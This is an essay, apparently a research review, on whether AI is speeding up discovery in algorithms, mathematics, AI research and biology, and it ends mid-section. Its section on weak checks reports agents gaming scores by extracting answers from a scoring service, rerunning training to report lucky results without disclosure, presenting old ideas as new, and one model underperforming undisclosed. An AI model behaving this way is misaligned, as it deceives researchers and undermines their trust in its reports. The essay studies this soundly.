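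METR followed seven long-running records of algorithm optimisation and found no clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 points a year on the standard rating scale since 2013, with no sign of a change. Its developers credit a language model with only one edit, which made the program 0.6% faster. Yearly releases of Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems, brought speed-ups of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% from 2022 to 2025. AI set a record for training an image classifier, cutting the time by about 23%, but people had made similar reductions before. In the nanoGPT contest, METR counted five AI contributions by August, still a small share of the total. Progress there has been steadier since September 2025, and METR thinks some contestants may have used AI without saying so.

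METR was puzzled by the flat records, because AI systems had beaten the best known results on several optimisation problems at little cost. It offers four possible reasons for the differences between fields. People may have used far more compute to look for software flaws, and Anthropic alone pledged up to $100 million in model use for finding and fixing them. Language models may be better at some kinds of problem. AI companies may keep faster algorithms to themselves. A real acceleration may not show where the records are poor. AI agents collected and analysed the survey's data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

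The apple-picking model suggests a further reason. Programmers have written an enormous amount of software that nobody has examined closely, and they write more every day, so agents looking for flaws still have many easy ones to find. Stockfish's developers have been testing small changes to one program for more than a decade and have probably found most of the easy improvements. This explanation fits the pattern, but so does the difference in how much compute each field has used for discovery, and nobody has published those figures.

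In mathematics, there is now much less doubt that discoveries will keep coming. Six of the seven Millennium problems were still open when METR made its survey. AI has since solved two of them, Navier–Stokes in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November.

### The local smoothing proof

A result about waves from October 2026 is a harder test of the idea that agents solve only easy problems. When a circular ripple runs inward, it piles up at the centre for a moment and then spreads out again. In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which is roughly that waves can focus very strongly only for a short time.

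The conjecture matters well beyond waves because it implies Stein's restriction conjecture, another central problem in analysis, and the Kakeya conjecture. The Kakeya conjecture states that a region containing needles of length one pointing in every direction must have the full dimension of the space around it, even though its volume can be zero. According to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), Guth, Wang and Zhang proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019, and Wang and Zahl proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025.

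OpenAI's models then proved local smoothing in every dimension, and with it the other two conjectures. The proof depends on a newly constructed auxiliary equation. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October, checked it in Lean the next day, and published it on 26 October. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes this and two other results as "a form of raw research data" that specialists still have to turn into understanding.

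Leading specialists had worked on local smoothing for 35 years, so by human standards it was a high apple. The result doesn't refute the apple-picking model, though, because Cunningham and Shetty set no limit on how much λ can rise from one generation to the next. This also makes the model hard to refute, since any surprising success can be explained by a rise in λ. The evidence against it would be stronger if a single unchanged AI system kept solving problems from a fixed list at a steady rate as its users spent more on it. Checking this would require a record of all the system's attempts, including the failures, which announcements of individual proofs don't provide.

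The proof counts against two judgements from the spring of 2026. One was that AI was mainly solving the easiest of many neglected problems. The other was Tao's complaint that the tools either succeed or fail, and are very bad at finding intermediate steps. A new equation that makes a proof possible looks like an intermediate step, and other mathematicians may find uses for it.

OpenAI's October announcement also weakens the assumption of a fixed tree, because one of the other results reopened many questions. That result, also checked in Lean, disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that any method for solving certain logical puzzles must take exponentially longer as the puzzles grow. 杨 reports that hundreds of papers had relied on the hypothesis to show that other tasks must be slow. Researchers now have to ask again how fast a computer could do each of those tasks.

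### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

If λ is rising quickly, each generation of models should be much better than the last. OpenAI published unusual evidence about this in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that progress in AI comes mostly from pretraining, and that other methods mainly harness the intelligence it produces. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, therefore released its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

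Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the tokens, which are roughly words. A probability of one half for the right word gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one quarter gives 1.39.

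OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the probability that a model typically gives to the right token grew by 2% a year before the change and has grown at a rate of 17% a year since.

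Cunningham and Shetty had drawn pretraining as a tree with most of its apples near the top, meaning that most improvements are hard to reach, because testing an idea at full scale is slow and expensive. If agents caused the fall in loss, they made progress where the two researchers least expected it. But the record doesn't show who or what caused the fall. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute, because a plot against dates can't separate the effect of better ideas from the effect of more chips.

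Human research may account for most of the steep fall in loss. A commenter in *gw's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company applied a backlog of ordinary human research and caught up on scale, and the steep fall will end when the backlog runs out. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, also finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, which fits a long delay followed by a catch-up. The blogger adds that OpenAI's test sample was small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though the blogger doubts it.

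Better training data could also have contributed. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each combination of training methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance 12-fold, and better methods 3.7-fold. Their study stops before the recent fall and uses far less compute than the large companies, so it shows only that data can matter more than methods.

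Pretraining loss is also a poor measure of λ. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes Anthropic's loss curve, also stresses that pretraining loss does not reflect that stage of training. Two broad capability indexes show no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for this mismatch, which is that models differ in how well they use additional tokens when writing.

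The proofs are better evidence than the loss record that λ has risen quickly. Within six months, models solved problems about unit distances, polynomial maps, fluids and waves that had been open for decades. People had already stated each problem precisely, so these results show a greater reach only in fields with precisely stated problems.

### Whether AI can extend its own reach

Bursts of discoveries can add up to a steady flow if better AI models keep arriving. Companies will have more chips to train them on, but they also need new ideas about training, and those could run out too. Cunningham and Shetty therefore add a version of their model in which the apples are discoveries in AI research, and picking them makes the next robot taller. Above some minimum, each apple adds β to its height. If the apples are evenly spread, a robot that is 0.1 taller picks 0.1 more of the tree, which makes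 the next robot 0.1 × β taller.

If β is 0.8 and people add nothing, the successive gains in height are 0.1, 0.08, 0.064 and so on, and progress stops once they add up to 0.5. If β is 1.2, the gains are 0.1, 0.12, 0.144 and so on, so each generation improves by more than the one before. If the apples are unevenly spread, progress speeds up where they are dense and may stop where they are sparse. Cunningham and Shetty call this only a proof of concept, and nobody has measured β. The loop also applies only to AI research, because a theorem about waves, for example, does little to improve the next language model.

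Pachocki expects AI to help bring a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027. Some evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up its own development. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thinks, without decisive evidence, that AI probably drove much of the acceleration. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes METR's finding to show that better models add more research labour than he had thought. He now finds it moderately more likely that the loop of AI improving AI will sustain itself, but he still thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could stop it.

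The blogger nostalgebraist draws a different conclusion in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment page still in use. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. AI agents were then too weak to have helped much. Anthropic could have sped up a year later because it adopted the same method later. If each gain in AI were speeding up the next, the pace at one company should double and later double again, but in the sparse data so far each company has sped up only once.

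## Why checking answers matters so much

According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up when they adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, in which a verifier determines which attempts are rewarded. A verifier is also useful after training, when a laboratory runs the model thousands of times on one problem and has to pick out the right answer.

The board game Go shows how much a system can learn from a verifier. The rules determine who has won, so Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero could learn by playing against itself, without any human games. Over 40 days of training, it rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had developed over thousands of years, then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which top players now study, according to David Silver, one of its developers (quoted in *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). A human teacher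 who rewarded only moves that looked sensible might have trained it not to play its new sequences.

Verifiers differ in how much they reveal about a failure. A lock with a six-digit code that only opens or stays shut takes about 500,000 tries to open on average. If the lock also showed how many digits were right, you could change one digit at a time and open it in fewer than 60 tries. *Test-Time Self-Distillation* makes the same point about training, that a model learns nothing from a yes-or-no reward until it has found a solution, while a graded score lets it improve on poor ones. The paper uses a technique called SDPO to help the model learn more from yes-or-no problems. The model reads the feedback on its failed attempts and is trained to answer as it would with that feedback, even without seeing it.

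*An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training* compares training on verified rewards to natural selection. The model generates varied attempts, the verifier selects which ones to reinforce, and the paper argues that this process produces real knowledge. If the comparison is right, the process will also favour anything else the verifier accepts, whether or not people wanted it.

Once a model is trained, a verifier saves people's time. Suppose again that the model finds the right idea once in 10,000 tries. An expert who spent an hour on each try would need five working years to read them all, while a proof checker that takes three seconds per try would finish overnight. But the checker has to be very reliable. If it accepts 1% of bad answers, it will pass about 100 of them along with the good one, and the expert will have to read them all to find it.

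### From proof checkers to expert judgement

In some kinds of research, a laboratory can check many more attempts without using people's time than in others. The table lists the main kinds of check, starting with those that require the least human work.

| Check | Example | What one check takes | How a bad result can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A theorem in Lean | Computer time | The formal statement differs from the intended one |
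| Benchmark score | A faster way to train a small model | Computer time, from minutes to days | The method exploits luck or a quirk of the test |
| Simulation | A wing in a simulated airflow | Computer time, often a lot | The simulator leaves out something real |
| Experiment | A drug trial | Materials, staff, and days to years | Chance or faulty measurement |
| Expert judgement | Whether a paper deserves publication | Hours or days of a specialist's time | The expert misses an error or has odd preferences |

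These ways of checking aren't ranked by reliability. A good experiment is better evidence about the world than a simulation, but it is slower. Expert judgement can be quicker than an experiment, but it is hard to automate and experts often disagree. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

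One field can appear in several rows. In cryptography, researchers could check the HAWK attack by running it, but two of them needed nearly a month to check the AES attack.

METR observes that most scientists' work can't be measured by a single number, and that when a problem can be, its answers are usually easy to check. Ease of checking only partly explains where discovery has sped up, because algorithm optimisation has shown no clear acceleration even though every attempt gets a score. When answers are easy to check, a laboratory can use a lot of compute to search for them, but there may not be many good answers left to find.

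### Two long proofs in Lean

Lean can check a proof only after someone has written it in Lean, and this translation used to take specialists years. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, leads a community project, begun in 2024, to translate a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he has a five-year grant for the work. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's Claude produced a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026).

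The agents used a platform called Prove2Me, which members of DAPLab, a Columbia University group, helped to build. DAPLab (2026) describes it as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent can work on one statement while others work on the statements it depends on, and Lean checks that the finished parts fit together. The agents can therefore use each other's results without trusting each other.

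In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that its new model had formalised the theorem in 30 hours. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced the formal proof. If this was the 30-hour run, the elapsed time fell ninefold, but the number of agents probably rose by more than that, so the total work may not have fallen.

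In October the company Axiom Math formalised a much longer proof. In mathematics, a group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification theorem lists them all: 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to some 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

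The work exposed many small mistakes in the published articles and 34 noteworthy problems. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe the different route taken by the formal proof in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

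Mathematicians already accepted both theorems, and the agents could follow published arguments. The two projects are therefore better evidence about the cost of checking than about agents' ability to make discoveries, although Axiom's work also produced a new result in group theory. Both projects suggest mathematicians could afford to have machines check much of the existing literature.

### What a checked proof leaves open

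Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement matches what people meant. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard writes two lines of Lean that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement, though it would reject any attempted proof.

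A specialist can usually spot such a slip quickly, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines, including the definitions of the sporadic groups. In November, Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked these carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's agents proved it. If a mistaken definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and could not be proved. A mistake that made the list too broad would be harder to notice, because the theorem would still be true.

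People can also misunderstand what a check covers. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code checks only a lesser result from the paper. OpenAI had never said the code covered more.

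The checker can have bugs too. The security company Trail of Bits found one that made Lean accept a short, fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A newer version of Lean fixes the bug (Trail of Bits, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). Anyone can run an old proof through the corrected version, which is much easier than asking experts to reread 15,000 pages.

A check also doesn't show that anyone can use the result. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI company, Math, Inc., formalised results about packing spheres that another team was already working on. That team found it easier to throw the machine-written code away than to clean it up. Anthropic acknowledges that its Fermat code isn't yet in a form that Lean's main library would accept.

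Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a project that emphasizes reuse more. In November the company released a Lean version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, as a library that people and agents can import. Lean can check an answer only if someone has defined the terms of the question, so each good library helps discovery by making more questions checkable.

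### Agents that beat two researchers

Outside mathematics, researchers sometimes create a verifier by turning a vague question into a score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, did this for a problem in AI safety: how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In their version, a small language model plays the supervisor. It labels examples, often wrongly, and a larger model has to learn from those labels. For instance, the models have to pick the better of two chatbot answers. The score compares the student with its teacher and with the same student trained on correct labels:

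score = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher were right 60% of the time and a student with correct labels were right 80% of the time, a student that was right 70% of the time would score 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then invented and tested their own methods, sharing their findings as they went. They reached 0.97 within five days, and the work cost about $18,000.

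The comparison is biased towards the agents. They worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps seven times as long as the two people, who only tuned earlier methods. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them fit their methods to the test. People also gave each agent a different starting direction. When nine agents had to choose their own directions, they soon converged on a few, such as having the student learn from its own answers, and made slower progress.

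The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, so it wasn't limited to one dataset. When the researchers tried another of the agents' top methods on a much larger model with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. The researchers suspect that they set it up poorly.

### Two studies in which agents fell short

Epoch AI tested whether agents could match a successful human invention, SDPO, the feedback-learning technique described earlier. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to find a new way to improve a model after pretraining. Neither model had seen SDPO or had internet access.

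On a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the method's slower training and leaving out changes the task did not allow. Fable's method brought no real improvement.

The agents had trouble carrying out an idea as well as thinking of one. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that seemed to have memorised the SDPO paper, scored highest but still fell short of the original result. In a separate test, Fable 5 fell short even when given the text of the paper.

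Kirgis and colleagues studied research tasks that had no score to improve. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for GPUs to write a paper. An author of the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper.

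The agents' papers received a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents handled nearly all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and started from hypotheses much like the human researchers'. But they dropped good ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

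Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI system had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach, but scores this low are unlikely to come from bias alone. Kirgis and colleagues have published most of the material so that others can judge the work.

### Whether the score explains the difference

| | Wen and colleagues | Owen and Bye | Kirgis and colleagues |
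|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Score to improve | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human work for comparison | A week of tuning older methods | A successful new technique | Papers that took months |
| Result | 0.97 against 0.23 | At most 15% of the human gain | Two clear rejections |

Epoch's agents also had a score but did not do well, so having a score can't fully explain the success. Better models can't explain it either, because the agents that succeeded used the oldest of the four models.

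The computing time needed to score each idea probably matters, because it limits how many ideas can be tried. Wen and colleagues chose small models so that each training run took less than two hours and nine agents could try many ideas in five days. If each run took 100 GPU-hours, for example, 3,000 GPU-hours would allow only 30 runs.

The human baselines also differed. Epoch's agents were compared with SDPO, a technique that worked well enough to publish, while Anthropic's were compared with two people who spent a week on existing methods. Epoch's agents might have beaten two people with only a week, and Anthropic's might have lost to a group that had worked on the problem for a year.

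A score still helps in one way, by showing an agent whether its idea is good and when it has done enough. In the third study, Kirgis's agents had to decide both for themselves, and did so badly. Researchers could measure how much a score helps by giving the same agents the same question with and without one.

### What weak checks let through

Wen and colleagues' agents found several ways to raise their score without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often right. On coding questions, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they no longer needed the weak teacher. They also extracted correct answers from the scoring service by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score went up. The researchers had not predicted these tricks. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at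 around ten.

In Epoch's study, both models repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the luckier results. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model it was training that happened to score well. Reporting only the best runs can make a useless method look good. If chance moves each result up or down by about one point, the best of 20 runs will be almost two points too high on average. Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both models also presented old ideas as new.

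Kirgis and colleagues found no such cheating. Their agents dropped attractive claims that the evidence contradicted. The agents did overstate their findings, drawing broad conclusions from a few failed tests, which one reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some tasks without disclosing this, which is another reason to check results that people can't easily judge.

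Dharna and colleagues argue that the same trial and error produces both discoveries and exploits. AlphaGo Zero's new openings and the extracted test answers both came from systems that pursued a score in unexpected ways. Winning at Go was the developers' actual goal, but a high score on one dataset was only a stand-in for a good method. Wen and colleagues recommend testing such methods on entirely new data, which removes much of the benefit of gaming the old test.

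### Whether the gap is permanent

In softer fields, a verifier would have to learn from human judgements, which is the best reason to think that AI will always lag there. Reviewers disagree, share blind spots, and may not recognise work better than their own. A learned verifier could pick up all these faults, and a model trained against it would learn to exploit them. Averaging many opinions would reduce random disagreement but not the shared blind spots.

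There is some evidence on the other side. Kirgis's agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents' own reviewer rejected every draft in 15 rounds of revision. If AI systems can recognise bad research more easily than do good research, developers could use AI reviews as a reward in training. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. An outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight. A proper test would include excellent papers as well as bad ones written to please the reviewer.

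People can also build new verifiers, as Wen and colleagues did. These researchers now see designing good measures, rather than proposing ideas, as the main bottleneck in AI safety research. They found that checking the agents' methods was much quicker than inventing them would have been, but they expect later ideas to be harder to check.

Neither group that reported failure calls it permanent. Owen and Bye write that recent models do far better on their task than models from a year earlier would have. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary of the Kirgis study, raises the question of how quickly better training could overcome the agents' weaknesses. But Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who co-wrote that study, wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks is growing.

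*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that nothing observed so far would stop AI research at Anthropic from speeding up further. This is evidence against a fixed barrier, since a company's research includes many questions whose answers are hard to score clearly. But people at Anthropic can still supply the judgement that the agents in the Kirgis study lacked.

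There is therefore little evidence that the gap is permanent, but nobody has yet shown that a learned verifier can reliably recognise excellent open-ended work. Some judgements also take time, because the value of a new concept may become clear only after other researchers have used it. In mathematics, a laboratory might speed this up by giving the concept to agents and counting how many proofs become shorter, but in biology someone would have to test it on living things.

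## Where experiments and data limit what thinking can do

A laboratory that tests an idea on living things has to wait for the result, however quickly a model came up with the idea. Many sceptics think this severely limits what compute can do outside mathematics, because people have to learn facts about nature by observation. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) compares today's language models to a student who has learned mostly from textbooks. Textbooks contain what people have already found, but scientists also need new observations. If models need them too, their progress will depend on how fast people can collect those observations.

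Shannon's inequality supports part of this objection, since no program can recover a fact that left no trace in its data. But it doesn't determine how much a program could learn from existing data, and people disagree widely about that.

### Three frames of a falling apple

In *That Alien Message* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that data contain far more information than people extract from them. In his story, a civilisation full of Einsteins receives a grid of about four million bits every ten years, and works out much of the physics of the senders' universe from the first few grids. He claims that a vast intelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as the most likely theory.

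Yudkowsky accepts that data limits how much thinking can infer. On average, one bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how probable they are. But repeated halving narrows the possibilities quickly. Twenty ideal bits would pick one theory out of a million, and a webcam frame contains millions of bits.

titotal, a blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, replied in 2023 that most of those bits are useless. A very sharp camera in a dark room with its lens cap on records little more than a cheap one. Once a few frames have shown that the apple falls with constant acceleration, the 2,001st frame adds almost nothing.

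Many different laws would also fit the frames. The ground might push or pull on everything equally, objects might accelerate unless something stops them, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10^25 times as heavy as the apple. Two falling apples don't visibly move towards each other, which seems to count against Newton. But by his law, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured such a force in the 1790s, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

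Choosing general relativity over Newton's theory takes even finer measurements. Astronomers had found that Mercury's orbit turns about a hundredth of a degree more per century than Newton's theory predicts, and no video of an apple contains that fact. titotal had also illustrated the post with computer graphics of an apple and some grass, made by programs that contained neither theory of gravity.

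The two writers are partly answering different questions. Yudkowsky claims that a great enough intelligence would think of the right theory, while titotal shows that three frames of video couldn't establish that it was right. Yudkowsky's claim is more plausible than it first sounds, because general relativity grew out of the fact that someone in a closed lift can't tell gravity from acceleration, which is the same ambiguity titotal finds in the video. Still, to know which theory is true, someone has to make the right observation, often with equipment built for the purpose. Real AI systems start with far more than three frames, since they have read much of the scientific literature. titotal expects that an AI would still have needed the experiments people did, but could have worked out the laws of physics from them much faster.

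### Whether a field has hidden structure

How far thinking can replace observation depends on the field. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, imagines farmers looking for the best way to grow a crop, and distinguishes three kinds of landscape. Suppose a farmer can choose among 1,000 planting depths. On a random landscape, the yield at one depth is unrelated to the yield at any other, so the farmer has to try all 1,000 to be sure of finding the best. Intelligence helps only in remembering which depths have been tried. On a rugged landscape, nearby depths give similar yields, so the farmer can use each trial to estimate the yields at neighbouring depths, and a simple rule is enough to do this. On a regular landscape, a deeper pattern connects the yields at distant depths. If the yields follow a parabola, for example, the farmer can calculate the best depth from three accurate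 measurements, provided the farmer recognises the pattern.

Cunningham expects AI to have little effect on finding new species, viruses or planets, and a large effect on protein folding and the search for candidate drugs. But nobody can be sure which kind of landscape a field has until someone finds a pattern, because a regular landscape can look random to someone who has measured only a few points. One field can also contain both kinds. Researchers had to read the first human genome letter by letter, but they can now use it to predict nearly all of the next person's.

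### What AlphaFold needed and what it leaves undone

Even a short chain of amino acids has too many possible shapes for a computer to try them all, but protein folding turned out to have many regularities that help predict the right one. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only if the other changes to match. Comparing versions of a protein from many species therefore shows which parts change together and so probably lie close together. AlphaFold learned to combine this evidence with patterns in protein structures that people had already measured.

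Those measurements took laboratories half a century. Researchers have deposited protein structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971, and AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 of them. At a common estimate of roughly $100,000 per structure, those cost about $17 billion to determine. According to King, the public database of AlphaFold's predictions now covers more than 200 million proteins, over 1,000 for every structure it learned from. AlphaFold made the old experiments far more valuable, but it could not have been trained without them.

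Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, cite Demis Hassabis's three conditions for a problem to suit this approach. The problem must have too many possible answers to search one by one, a clear objective to train towards, and enough data, real or simulated. Many fields meet the first two conditions but have no archive like the Protein Data Bank.

Predicting a protein's shape is also only one step towards a treatment. According to Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, a team designing a cancer drug has to identify a mutation that drives the cancer and find out how the affected protein behaves, which depends partly on chemical tags that cells add to it. The team then needs a compound that disrupts the protein strongly enough without serious side effects, and has to test that compound in cells, animals and people. AlphaFold 3 helps with one more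 of these steps by predicting how proteins and small molecules fit together. Jones concludes that enormous gains on a narrow set of tasks have not, on their own, sped up drug design much overall.

### Connecting models to laboratories

Several recent systems propose experiments as well as making predictions. Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in February 2025, uses several agents to generate, debate and rank biomedical hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. His team had worked on this for about a decade and had found, but not yet published, that the DNA travels in particles that pick up tails from different viruses. The system ranked that explanation first after two days, but the evidence that it was right came from his laboratory. Penadés said the parts of the answer had already appeared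 separately in the literature and the system had put them together, much as Swanson did with fish oil.

Robin, an AI system built by the non-profit FutureHouse and announced in May 2025, looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It proposed helping a layer of cells in the eye to clear away debris. People ran the tests it suggested, and Robin analysed the results and chose the next tests. It settled on ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. The drug made the cells take up more debris in a dish, but that is far from showing that it protects anyone's sight.

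Kosmos, a successor from the company Edison Scientific, works on data scientists have already collected. In a run of up to 12 hours, it reads about 1,500 papers and writes about 42,000 lines of code. Independent scientists judged 79% of the statements in its reports accurate. The figure was 86% for statements based on data analysis, but only 58% for interpretations of the findings. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that for both Robin and Kosmos, people chose the problem, supplied the data and decided what would count as success.

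*EurekaBench* (October 2026) found a similar weakness in interpretation. The benchmark lets agents run long series of experiments and look for the mechanism behind an observation. In one task from plasma physics, different models of turbulence predict different power outputs for the same fusion reactor. The best agents predicted about as accurately as human scientists, or better, but scored far lower on whether their mechanism led to any insight, such as what turbulence would do in a larger reactor. They tended to keep improving their predictions at the expense of explanation. So the ability to run experiments doesn't by itself give an agent insight into what they mean.

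Robots can do much of the physical work in experiments. King calls a laboratory "self-driving" when software chooses the experiments, machines run them, and the results determine what to try next. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to such a laboratory to find cheaper recipes for making protein outside living cells. The system tried more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost by 40%. The project used only one protein, and each test was quick and produced a number, so it resembled the scored computing tasks on which agents do well.

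Interpreting a physical result can be harder. In 2023 researchers at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days. A group including the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the X-ray measurements and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. In many cases the software had probably mistaken a known compound with less regularly arranged atoms for a new one.

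### How AI-found drugs fare in patients

Drug trials are the hardest test of these predictions. Jayatunga and colleagues counted the results of AI-discovered drugs up to the end of 2023. In phase I, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. In phase II, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about average. With only ten trials, the true phase II success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Still, the pattern would make sense if AI is better at designing a safe molecule than at identifying which biological process causes a disease.

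Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is a more encouraging case because AI helped choose both its target and its molecule. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. In a phase II trial published in June 2025, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while the 17 on a placebo lost an average of 20 millilitres. Larger trials have to confirm this. Another company, Recursion, used automated analysis of cell images to find REC-994, a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain. It dropped the drug in May 2025 because longer follow-up did not confirm its early promise.

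Insilico took about 18 months to get from a target to a candidate molecule. Testing in people began in 2021, and the phase II results came out almost four years later. Instant design would have saved about 18 months but would not have shortened the longer period of human testing.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

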